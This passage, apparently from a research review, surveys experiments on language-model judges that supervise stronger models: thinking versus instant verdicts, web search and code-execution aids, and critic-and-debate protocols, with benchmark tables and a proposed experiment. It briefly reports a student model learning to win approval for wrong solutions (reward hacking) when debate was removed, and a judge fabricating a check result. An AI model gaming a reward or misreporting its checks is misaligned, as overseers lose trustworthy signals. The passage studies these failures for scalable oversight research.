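Some newer models can answer either immediately or after a long private chain of thought, so researchers can compare the two modes using the same weights. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, testing three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a set of paired replies where one is known to be better. Its Chat Hard category has pairs with subtle differences, Safety is largely about when to refuse a request, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code. The judges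 saw each pair in both orders.

| Judge and aid | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, no thinking | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 1 |
| 0.6B, thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 1.4–4.3 |
| 1.7B, no thinking | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 1 |
| 1.7B, thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 1.3–2.9 |
| 4B, no thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
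| 4B, three samples combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| 4B, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| 4B, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| 4B, thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

On mathematics and code, thinking added 19 to 21 points at every model size, far more than any gain Kenton and colleagues could have missed. Combining three verdicts given without thinking used more compute than thinking did and added less than a point, as one would expect from a model that mostly gives the same verdict each time.

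The results differ in the Safety column, where thinking added almost nothing for the two smaller judges and 3.5 points for the largest, while a rubric added 11 points for the largest judge and 13 for the 1.7B one. The rubric defines proper refusal and excessive caution. A judge can't deduce these rules by thinking harder, because they are somebody's policy. This single experiment shows the same contrast as the article and the logic puzzle, between a judge that must be given a missing fact or rule and one that has all the information but may still need to reason its way to the answer.

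Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, wrote a reference answer for each question. On Reasoning, having this answer raised the 4B judge's score by 8.6 points, less than half of what thinking added, and slightly lowered the 0.6B judge's score. A very small judge apparently can't make use of a good reference answer.

Jayarao and colleagues also found that thinking corrected 16.6% of the 4B judge's verdicts on Reasoning and changed 1.7% from right to wrong. That is a much better balance than voting achieved in the very small models that Yang and colleagues tested.

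The thinking judge was also less often swayed by padding. When a program added extra words to the worse reply, the thinking judge kept its verdict 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the instant judge. By Li and Cai's analysis, removing a consistent bias like this should help a student more than removing scattered errors, but Jayarao and colleagues did not train a student.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, repeated the comparison on three sets of paired replies with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The largest gains were again in mathematics and code. On knowledge and safety questions, thinking helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of the cases they examined, the longer reasoning introduced irrelevant considerations that changed a correct verdict. On three preference datasets, thinking used between 3 and 11 times as many tokens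 as answering directly. The 4B judge could not identify when thinking was worthwhile, and selected it for nearly every item when the researchers let it choose.

Their prompt for the instant judge still asked for a short explanation before the verdict. Their "thinking off" condition therefore resembles the 2024 chain-of-thought condition, and the gain comes from replacing a short explanation with long reasoning by a model trained for it. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) also supports this, although it compares different models. Older judges struggled to pick the correct program even with a chain of thought, while models trained to reason did much better.

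These results show that the null result of 2024 doesn't hold for judges in general. A small judge trained to reason labels mathematics and code far more accurately when it reasons first. The results don't show that Kenton and colleagues were wrong about the judges they tested, and the null result still roughly holds for questions of knowledge. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) found a similar split when models answered law school admission questions themselves. Over about a thousand questions, thinking raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning but by only 0.2 on reading comprehension, where the model is given the passage. But scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for improvement.

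### More thinking beyond the first few thousand tokens

Once a judge is reasoning, having it reason for longer does not always make it more accurate. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) varied how much judges reasoned before they passed or failed a proof. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference verdicts 72% of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and 84% at its highest. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84% of 200 proofs with about 2,400 tokens of reasoning, and on the same share with about 10,400, at four times the cost. Ten of its verdicts changed, but the changes canceled out. The judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) scored 96.5% at their default reasoning effort and 96.4% at low effort. On ambiguous items, where they had plenty of room to improve, they scored 64.2% at default effort and 64.5% at low effort.

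Reorganizing the task can help a weak judge more than a larger reasoning budget. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested judges on notes from medical consultations in which an important fact might be missing. On 151 pairs of notes, a high reasoning budget raised a judge's score at detecting omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A scaffold that first listed the facts and then checked them one by one reached 0.786. The judge reached only 0.699 when it had time to reason and a list of facts in its prompt, with nothing making it check the list item by item.

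### Thinking, debate and a student

The tests with thinking on and off mostly leave out debates, so they can't show whether a judge's own reasoning makes it ignore better arguments. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same lead author as the 2024 experiments, comes closer to testing this. It also trains a student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on mathematics by reinforcement learning, with verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. In one version, the judge had to reply briefly and without reasoning first.

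When the judge's reasoning was restricted and the form of debate stayed the same, its verdicts became much less reliable as training went on. This suggests that reasoning had not been distracting the judge from the debate. Without any debate, the student learned faster how to win approval for wrong solutions. Adding one more turn of debate brought the student's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the unrestricted judge, so arguments from the strong model could replace some of the judge's reasoning, at least on mathematics.

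## Labelers that search the web or run code

Kenton and colleagues gave their judges the right article. A labeler with a search engine has to find the page itself, and one with a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes) has to think of a test. A limited literature search found no experiment in which a less capable supervisor used such tools and a stronger student was then trained on its labels. Most of the closest studies measured only label quality, but two went on to train a model.

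### Two projects that trained a student

The closer of the two concerns programming, where a unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write unit tests from a problem's description. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to write programs, using the programs' results on those tests as the reward. After 150 training steps, the 14B model had improved about as much as a copy trained on correct, ready-made tests.

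The 4B supervisor is smaller than the student but not weaker. It is a newer model that reasons at length, and it solves 74.6% of LiveBench's coding problems, compared with 36.4% for the student before this training. The experiment never has the supervisor grade programs without running them, so we can't tell how much the interpreter contributed.

Their analysis does explain why flawed tests can still be useful. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Suppose that correct programs pass all correct tests and fail all wrong ones. Counting passed tests then separates correct programs from wrong ones, given enough tests, exactly when

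$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00} > 0.$$

The first term is how often a test favors the correct program, and the second is how often it favors the wrong one. In one training run, $p_{01}$ was 36.5% and $p_{00}$ was 9.1%. With those values, $\mu$ is positive if more than about one test in eight is correct. But like Condorcet's theorem, the formula assumes independence, so more tests won't help a model that always misreads the problem the same way.

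Tests can also be correct but too easy. In *ATGen* (2025), a code model trained on tests from an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct soon earned the full reward for formatting but learned little else, because the tests were too weak. When the tests came instead from a 7B model trained to write harder ones, the reward kept rising.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared students trained on aided and unaided labels. The unaided labeler is ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The aided labeler, RewardAgent, combines ArmoRM's score with a factuality check by Llama 3 8B and Python scripts that test stated requirements such as a word limit. For each prompt, each labeler picked the best and worst of eight replies from Zephyr-7B, and a separate copy of Zephyr-7B then trained on each labeler's pairs.

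| Test of the student | Before training | ArmoRM labels | RewardAgent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |

The aided labels produced a better student on all four tests. However, the student is no larger than its labelers, and RewardAgent adds other models' judgments as well as tools. By default, its factuality check uses Llama's own knowledge instead of a search engine, so the gains on the two instruction tests are better evidence that tools help. Those gains also depended on the data. When the replies came from a variety of other models, RewardAgent led by only 0.8 points on IFEval and trailed by 0.7 points on CELLO.

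### Choosing between a search, a test and neither

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) studied the labels more closely in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* Their system picks the better of two replies in three steps:

1. A language model answers short questions about each reply, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs careful checking. The answers determine which of three tools to run: a fact checker, a code checker or a math checker.
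2. The fact checker searches the web. The other two write and run code.
3. The model reads the tools' findings along with both replies and chooses one.

If no tool seems useful for either reply, an ordinary judge decides without tools. If a tool seems useful for only one of them, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

| Dataset | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
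|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (factual texts, one with added errors) | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63 | 81 |
| LongFact | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78 | 80 |
| APPS (competition programming) | GPT-3.5 | 31 | 71 |
| APPS | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38 | 72 |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | GPT-4o, short prompt | 75 | 93 |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88 | 93 |

On LongFact, the detailed prompt alone raised GPT-4o's score by 15 points. The prompt has GPT-4o write its own answer before comparing the two texts. Searching the web added two more points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs of texts.

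The APPS result is large because the unaided judges did worse than guessing. GPT-4 had written all of the incorrect programs, while the correct ones came from the dataset, and the judges apparently preferred GPT-4's style. A student could easily learn that preference from the unaided labels. Code execution would probably add less on data without this difference in style.

Tools helped less on 116 grade-school math problems that Findeis and colleagues chose because GPT-4o had got them wrong. The tool-using judges scored about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better. One likely reason is that a model that misunderstands a word problem writes code based on the same misunderstanding, so running the code doesn't correct the mistake.

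On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class judges already scored above 97%, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, partly because the system left 74% of those pairs to the ordinary judge. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of the system's mistakes on these questions. In nine, it had chosen the wrong tool. For example, it fact-checked replies to a dangerous request and rated the more accurate one above a refusal. In 18, including some of those nine, the judge was wrong with or without tools.

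The fixed steps seem essential. When Findeis and colleagues simply gave GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter, its accuracy did not noticeably improve on any of four datasets. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give a verdict in the required format.

### Following one claim

Findeis and colleagues adapted the fact checker from the search-augmented factuality evaluator (SAFE), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a long answer into single claims and rewrites each to make sense on its own. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the question, searches Google for evidence on the rest, and rates each as supported or not supported by the results. Findeis and colleagues kept every step except the relevance check.

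Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's ratings with those of human annotators and, according to Findeis and colleagues, reported that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-experts. SAFE is therefore not always wrong when it disagrees with such annotators. On the LongFact pairs, human annotators who expressed a preference chose the text without added errors 77% of the time, slightly less often than the judges with tools.

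The results also depend on which source the system searches. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search, the number of supported claims per answer still correlated at 0.93 with SAFE's, but the number of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82. A claim can be unsupported because it is false or because the source doesn't mention it, and omissions are more common in a smaller source.

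One LongFact pair describes the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The first text gives it nine stories and the second gives it eight, which is correct. To label this pair, the system must first determine that the texts need fact-checking. It then extracts the claim that "the final design" had nine stories and must add the tower's name, because a search without it could return pages about any building.

The labeler can also go wrong in how it words the search query. A search for "Leaning Tower of Pisa nine stories" may bring up pages that repeat the error, while a search for the number of stories is neutral. According to *SAGE* (2025), evaluators of this kind typically search once per claim, whereas its own method reads the results, reconsiders and searches again. This takes more searches but gives the evaluator a chance to correct a poor first query.

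Even a good query can lead to an unreliable page, such as a travel site that counts the stories differently. The fact checker has no separate test of reliability, so the model has to judge the page itself. The model can also misread a good page. If the page gives "eight stories, including the bell chamber", the model might add the chamber again and get nine. The model also has to weigh this claim against everything else in the two texts, and if it wrongly flags an error in the second text, that could offset the real error it found in the first.

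A test that misses a bug is the coding equivalent of a poor search query. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its running maximum starts at 0. The program passes a correct test with the list 3, 7, 2, so the mistake goes unnoticed until a test uses a list like −4, −2, for which the program returns 0 instead of −2.

These failures probably affect a student differently. A bad page about Pisa gives the student one false fact, which has little effect on its answers to other questions. A tester that never tries negative numbers approves the same bug in every program, so the student can learn that the bug is acceptable.

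### Which failures grow as the labeler shrinks

Small models can gain the most from tools because they calculate badly and store few facts. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models to check sums and differences of three to ten three-digit numbers. The 1B-parameter model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, while the 3B model stayed accurate. Letting the 1B model write and run code removed most of its disadvantage.

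But small models also have more trouble using the tools. *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (2025) found that most models under 7 billion parameters failed when prompted to act as agents, often because they wrote code that was wrong or couldn't be parsed. After training on a larger model's examples, small agents matched models two to four times their size that had been trained only to reason in text.

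In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in judges that choose between two replies. The first column of scores shows the average across tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following.

| Judge | Mixed tests | CodeJudgeBench | IFBench (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4 | 34.5 | 62.2 |
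| Qwen3-4B with interpreter | 60.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-4B trained to use it | 76.3 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with interpreter | 65.7 | 54.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B trained to use it | 75.7 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8 | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with interpreter | 78.0 | 66.3 | 68.5 |

Giving the small judges a code interpreter without training them to use it did not improve them, and usually made them worse at judging code and instruction following. Training them to use it on about 26,000 labeled comparisons improved them substantially. Some of that improvement came from the training itself, but a judge trained on the same data without an interpreter did worse on reasoning and instruction following than one trained with it. The Qwen3 judges ran with thinking mode off, so the results don't show whether an interpreter helps more than longer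 reasoning.

In one comparison, each reply was supposed to be a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. The trained 8B judge wrote a short program, counted 58 Os in one reply and 60 in the other, and found that the second contained lowercase letters. The untrained judge counted 23 and 20 without running code, decided that both replies had failed, and then preferred the one it had counted at 20, claiming that it had more.

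Choosing the wrong tool is the failure that most clearly gets worse with a weaker labeler. Peng and colleagues compared a version of RewardAgent that chose its own tool with one that always used the appropriate check. On two sets of factual comparisons, always using the appropriate check raised the Llama 3 8B version's scores by 13 and 20 points, but raised those of the version built on the more capable GPT-4o mini by only 4 and 2. Someone who knows what kind of question each item is can avoid this failure by choosing the tool in advance.

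Small models also reject more good work by mistake. Kang and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama to write code that checks mathematical solutions, and compared their verdicts with those of GPT-4o mini's code. Of the solutions that the 1B model's code rejected, 13% had passed GPT-4o mini's check. For the 8B model this figure was 8%. Missed errors did not depend on size in the same way. The 1B and 8B models each let through about 31% of the solutions that GPT-4o mini's code rejected, and the 3B model let through 27%. (The paper's text describes the misses as false rejections, but its table counts a rejection as the positive outcome.)

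Results are less consistent when models write tests from scratch. Wang and colleagues found that, before special training, 36% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests were correct on a set of basic programming problems, compared with 73% for the 14B version. On competition problems both did poorly, at 19% and 21%.

There is less evidence on searching. A small model is presumably worse at detecting unreliable pages, because it has less knowledge that could contradict them. But a more capable labeler also has more correct knowledge that a bad page could override. When Peng and colleagues added Google results to RewardAgent, the GPT-4o mini version's score fell from 68.2 to 60.7 on one set of knowledge questions, while the Llama version's rose from 52.9 to 55.2. Both versions scored slightly lower overall.

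Kang and colleagues had their small models check answers on health, economics and history against three Wikipedia abstracts. This generally helped, but the results were unstable. Results were much better with background documents written by GPT-4o, although those documents also gave the small models a stronger model's knowledge. The prompt told the checker to accept any statement that the documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, so if a search found nothing relevant, the checker would approve the statement with no sign that the search had failed.

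### An experiment that would complete the chain

A full test would start with a supervisor that can use tools but is still clearly weaker than the student. Xu and colleagues' trained 4B judge scores above an unaided Gemini 2.5 Flash on their mixed tests, so a 4B supervisor may be too strong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' 0.6B Qwen3 teacher would leave a wider gap, and Kang and colleagues got tool use to work in models of 0.36B to 1B parameters. A 1.7B supervisor and a 14B student might be a reasonable pair, after a pilot run to confirm that the aided supervisor stays well below the ceiling.

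The supervisor would learn to use its tools from correct labels and its own successful attempts, as Xu and colleagues' judges did. If it learned from the student's demonstrations instead, it could acquire the student's knowledge along with the skill. After training, the supervisor would label statements of fact and programs with hidden tests. The facts should be ones that probably appeared in a large model's pretraining data, since the student won't see the search results.

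Every student would be the same two-output classifier and would learn from the labels alone.

| Labels from | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Supervisor, immediate verdict | The unaided baseline |
| Supervisor, longer reasoning or several votes | Whether the same compute helps without a tool |
| Supervisor with the tool | The effect of the aid |
| Supervisor with search results or test output from another item | Whether the content matters, or just the extra text and steps |
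| Untrained student with the tool | What the supervisor adds to the tool |
| Correct labels | The ceiling |

The supervisor that reasons without tools needs as much training on correct labels as the one with tools. Otherwise the effect of the extra training would be mistaken for an effect of the tools.

A comparison at equal compute has to count the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, since three web pages can easily be longer than the verdict. Code checks can add fairly little compute. In Kang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, checking a solution took about 4,400 tokens of written reasoning, and the code check added about 600. After they adjusted for the extra tokens, the code check still usually helped, although one type of verifier did better without it when the compute budget was small. The full test should therefore use several compute budgets, with search fees and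 running time reported separately.

The main measurements for the labels are accuracy, with wrong approvals and wrong rejections counted separately, and the step at which each error arose. Labeling some items several times would show which errors recur. The main result for the students is the difference in accuracy between those trained on tool-aided labels and those whose supervisor used the same compute for reasoning. If two students disagree on a tenth of 2,000 test items, this difference has a standard error of about 0.7 points. A two-point gain would therefore be detectable, though several training runs would still be necessary.

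The researchers should also run each supervisor on the test items and count how many of its mistakes its student repeats. Burns and colleagues treated students' imitation of supervisor errors as a central question. The count would also test the prediction that blind spots in a supervisor that runs code do more harm than the scattered bad pages found by one that searches the web.

Inspecting unlabeled outputs cannot replace training students as a way to choose the best aid. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors and their students make the same predictions, but a student that outperforms its supervisor in one case does worse than that supervisor in the other. Only correct labels can distinguish the two cases.

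Programming is probably the easier place to start, because Wang and colleagues have already built most of the needed setup. The first steps would be to replace their 4B tester with a model that codes worse than the student, and to add a copy of that model that grades programs without running them.

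## Weak judges that check a critic's claims

A code interpreter shows the labeler what a program does, whereas a critic only claims that the program is wrong, and the labeler has to decide whether to believe it. Elasky and colleagues tested whether such claims help a weak judge label a stronger model's answers, and found that the claims helped some judges a great deal and others not at all.

### One answer and one critic

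Two copies of the stronger model take part, one as proposer and one as critic:

1. The proposer solves a problem.
2. The critic examines the solution and either agrees or disagrees with it, giving reasons.
3. The two discuss the solution for two rounds.
4. The judge reads everything and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

The critic may agree with the proposer, unlike in debates that assign each side a position. The same judge also labels solutions under three simpler conditions: with the solution alone, with the critic's first statement added, or with the proposer's defense added and no critic. The last condition is a form of consultancy in which the consultant argues for an answer it chose itself.

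The problems are 976 competitive programming tasks from CodeContests+, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the predicted grid must match the correct one exactly.

Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1 because most of the solutions are correct, so a judge can be fairly accurate just by approving everything. For each label, precision $P$ is how often the judge is right when it uses that label, and recall $R$ is the share of solutions deserving the label that get it. Then

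$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{correct}) + F_1(\text{incorrect})}{2}.$$

A judge that approved every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.378, because its F1 on the "incorrect" label would be zero.

The table gives the share of problems each model solves alone, followed by the judge's gain from debate over consultancy, in percentage points.

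| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves | Judge solves | Macro-F1 gain | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 7.6 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
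| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, though the experiment could have missed a macro-F1 gain of 3 to 5 points.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report the accuracy figures in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post they updated in June 2026. A commenter had objected that macro-F1 favors a judge that uses both labels about equally often, even if it guesses. They calculated that in the first pairing, random labels in the same proportions as the judge's would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference far too small to explain a 14-point gain.

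### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must label solutions more accurately than the judge does from the solution alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them as testimony.

The researchers had Claude Opus review a sample of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code or deriving a puzzle's rule. The accuracies below are calculated from the paper's error rates. The last two columns give the percentage of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

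| Judge | Accuracy, solution alone | Critic's accuracy | Judge's accuracy with critic's first statement | Checks, solution alone | Checks, with critic's first statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3 | 89.4 | 88.7 | 94 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 78 | 100 |
| Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 98 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 61 | 25 |

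The three judges that benefited had much better critics and nearly always did some checking. The other two had critics about as accurate as themselves and checked far less once a critic was present. The same split appears in full transcripts. When debate replaced consultancy, the checking rate fell from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No human has verified Claude's ratings, but ordinary rating errors can't explain the largest of these drops.

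In one of the gpt-oss transcripts, the judge rejected a correct objection. The proposer's program should print 1 when its input is 0, but it prints 4. The critic pointed out that the program fails on 0 but misstated the output. The judge then wrote a table of checks that credited the program with a nonexistent special rule for 0, and dismissed the critic with 99% confidence. Elasky and colleagues count this as treating the critic's claim as testimony. But the judge did attempt a check and made up the result, so the problem may be inability as much as a failure to try.

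The paper's main example of successful checking comes from Qwen3.5-35B. The task is to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to $s$. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, when every other node hangs directly from the root, but the program rejects $s$ only if it is below $n$. When the judge saw the program alone, it retraced the examples in the problem statement and approved the program. After the debate, the judge tried $n=3$ and $s=3$, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

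The paper's summary credits the critic with pointing out the flaw, but in the full transcript the critic agrees with the program. The critic's working includes the correct minimum, but its instructions told it not to change its position, so it kept defending the program. The judge found the failing input on its own and marked both proposer and critic wrong. Similarly, in the paper's main puzzle example, Opus 4.6, as critic, noticed that the proposed grid contained two copies of the input, but decided that this proved nothing and accepted the grid. The judge took up the objection the critic had dropped and rejected the grid.

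### Does the judge add anything?

In both of those cases the judge corrected the critic. Across all the problems, though, the judges that benefited were about as accurate as their critics. Qwen3.5-35B scored 88.7% with a critic that scored 89.4% alone. For every mistake by the critic that this judge corrected, it must have rejected at least one of the critic's correct verdicts. The critic could have supplied the labels itself, as could the helper in Sang and colleagues' experiment.

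Elasky and colleagues also gave the Qwen transcripts to a stronger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the proposer and critic. With the solution alone, its macro-F1 was 0.801, and the 35B judge's was 0.661. With the critic's first statement, the two judges scored 0.847 and 0.846. The critic's ability seems to have limited both judges. The gain over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points with the stronger judge. This is good evidence for the first condition because the task and the critic stayed the same.

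No comparable test exists for the second condition, which may not be necessary for better labels. A judge that copied a more accurate critic without checking anything would match the critic's accuracy. Checking matters more when the critic is wrong or deceptive, and these critics had no incentive to deceive. In their later post, Elasky and colleagues suggest that the judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. The 35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop would happen anyway, because problems that defeat the critic are also harder for the judge. Comparing the judge's verdicts on those problems with and without the critic would show how much harm the critic does.

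The effects of the two conditions can't be separated with only five pairings, because both conditions hold in three and both fail in the other two. The three successful pairings also include the most capable models and both logic pairings. A useful test would pair gpt-oss-20B, which seldom checks, with the Qwen3.5-122B critic, which is more accurate than gpt-oss-20B on the same kind of programming task. If gpt-oss-20B's labels improved, a better critic would be enough. Every judge in the study also came from the same developer as its critic, and related models may miss the same errors.

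The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected that, because the critic is free to agree, the procedure is a "scaffolded grader" and not a true debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence about whether debate can expose a dishonest model, but it directly tests one way to help a labeler.

### Fewer wrong approvals

Compared with consultancy, debate mainly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the student to repeat it, which does more harm than missing a chance to reward a correct one. The results look different when debate is compared with a judge who sees only the solution, which is closer to an ordinary unaided supervisor. Each cell below gives wrong solutions approved, then correct solutions rejected, as percentages of all verdicts.

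| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |

For Opus 4.5, the critic's first statement slightly raised the rate of wrong approvals. The judge improved because it almost stopped rejecting correct grids, many of which it had rejected before. The proposer's own defense reduced those rejections by nearly the same amount, but it made the judge approve many more wrong grids.

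Rebuttals made no useful difference. For the three judges in the table, verdicts after the full debate matched those after the critic's first statement 94% to 99% of the time. Qwen3-4B's verdicts changed more often, 104 from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but its score did not improve. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where models might learn to use them better.

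Dropping the rebuttals also roughly halves token use. On the programming tasks with Qwen3.5-35B as judge, a full debate took about 60,300 tokens per problem and a single critique about 30,600. Consultancy took 38,000, so the critic's advantage over it can't come from extra compute. Adding a second independent consultant didn't bring consultancy up to the level of the single critique, and with Qwen3-4B as judge it lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

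However, a judge given only the solution used just 21,100 tokens. Elasky and colleagues kept the model settings the same across conditions and didn't test how the judge would do with more thinking time or several votes. That test would show whether the judge needs a critic or just more time. More time might be enough, since thinking helped small judges a lot on mathematics and code in Jayarao and colleagues' experiments.

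### Instructions that lowered the baseline

Qwen3.5-35B's gain from debate over consultancy also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions were to distrust the proposer's defense, trace an example, reject a program only with a specific failing input and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. Removing them raised the model's macro-F1 from 0.661 to 0.746 with the solution alone and from 0.692 to 0.774 in consultancy. Its debate scores barely changed, so the gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

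Elasky and colleagues think the skeptical instructions led the judge to reject correct programs. In one transcript, the judge overruled both the proposer and the critic by inventing a bug, even though the line above the one it cited prevents that bug. But wrongful rejections can't explain the whole difference, because they made up only 4.7% of the original verdicts and eliminating them all would have raised the score only to 0.71. The judge must also have approved fewer wrong programs, perhaps because the new prompt no longer told it to lean towards "correct".

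The simpler prompt isn't better for every judge. It lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in all four conditions, partly because the model more often gave verdicts in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

### Problems with an unreliable answer key

Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers so that they could tell when a judge was right, but some of the answers were wrong in their earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks. After a debate, judges approved 90% of the programs labelled wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. Many of those programs were actually correct. One task described a range of dates that included both ends, so January 1 to January 10 should give ten days, but its test accepted only nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

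This is a good reason to leave BigCodeBench out of the main experiments, but the researchers dropped it after debate had done badly on it. Repeating the experiments on datasets chosen in advance would be more convincing.

Mathematics raised a different difficulty because models often reached correct final answers through invalid steps, as Elasky and colleagues explained in an earlier version of the post. A critic can then find a real flaw and still lead the judge to reject a correct answer. The researchers suspected that the models had memorized the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the models still reached correct answers through invalid steps.

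They later included mathematics anyway, using three sets of olympiad problems. The table gives the judges' macro-F1.

| Judge | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts the first two pairings as successes because debate beat consultancy. But every judge did worse with consultancy than with no help, because the proposer's defense led them to approve wrong answers. Only Qwen3.5-35B did better with a critic than with the solution alone.

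Elasky and colleagues did not train students on these labels, so they did not test whether a student that started as a copy of the critic would learn the critic's mistakes.

### People who see the answer first

In all of these conditions, the judge sees the proposed answer before it decides, and a defense of that answer makes the judge more likely to accept it. People can react the same way. In two experiments, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025, *Confirmation bias*) asked people to judge an AI model's answers after telling them that the model was right most of the time, but not always. The questions covered medicine, law and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

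In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

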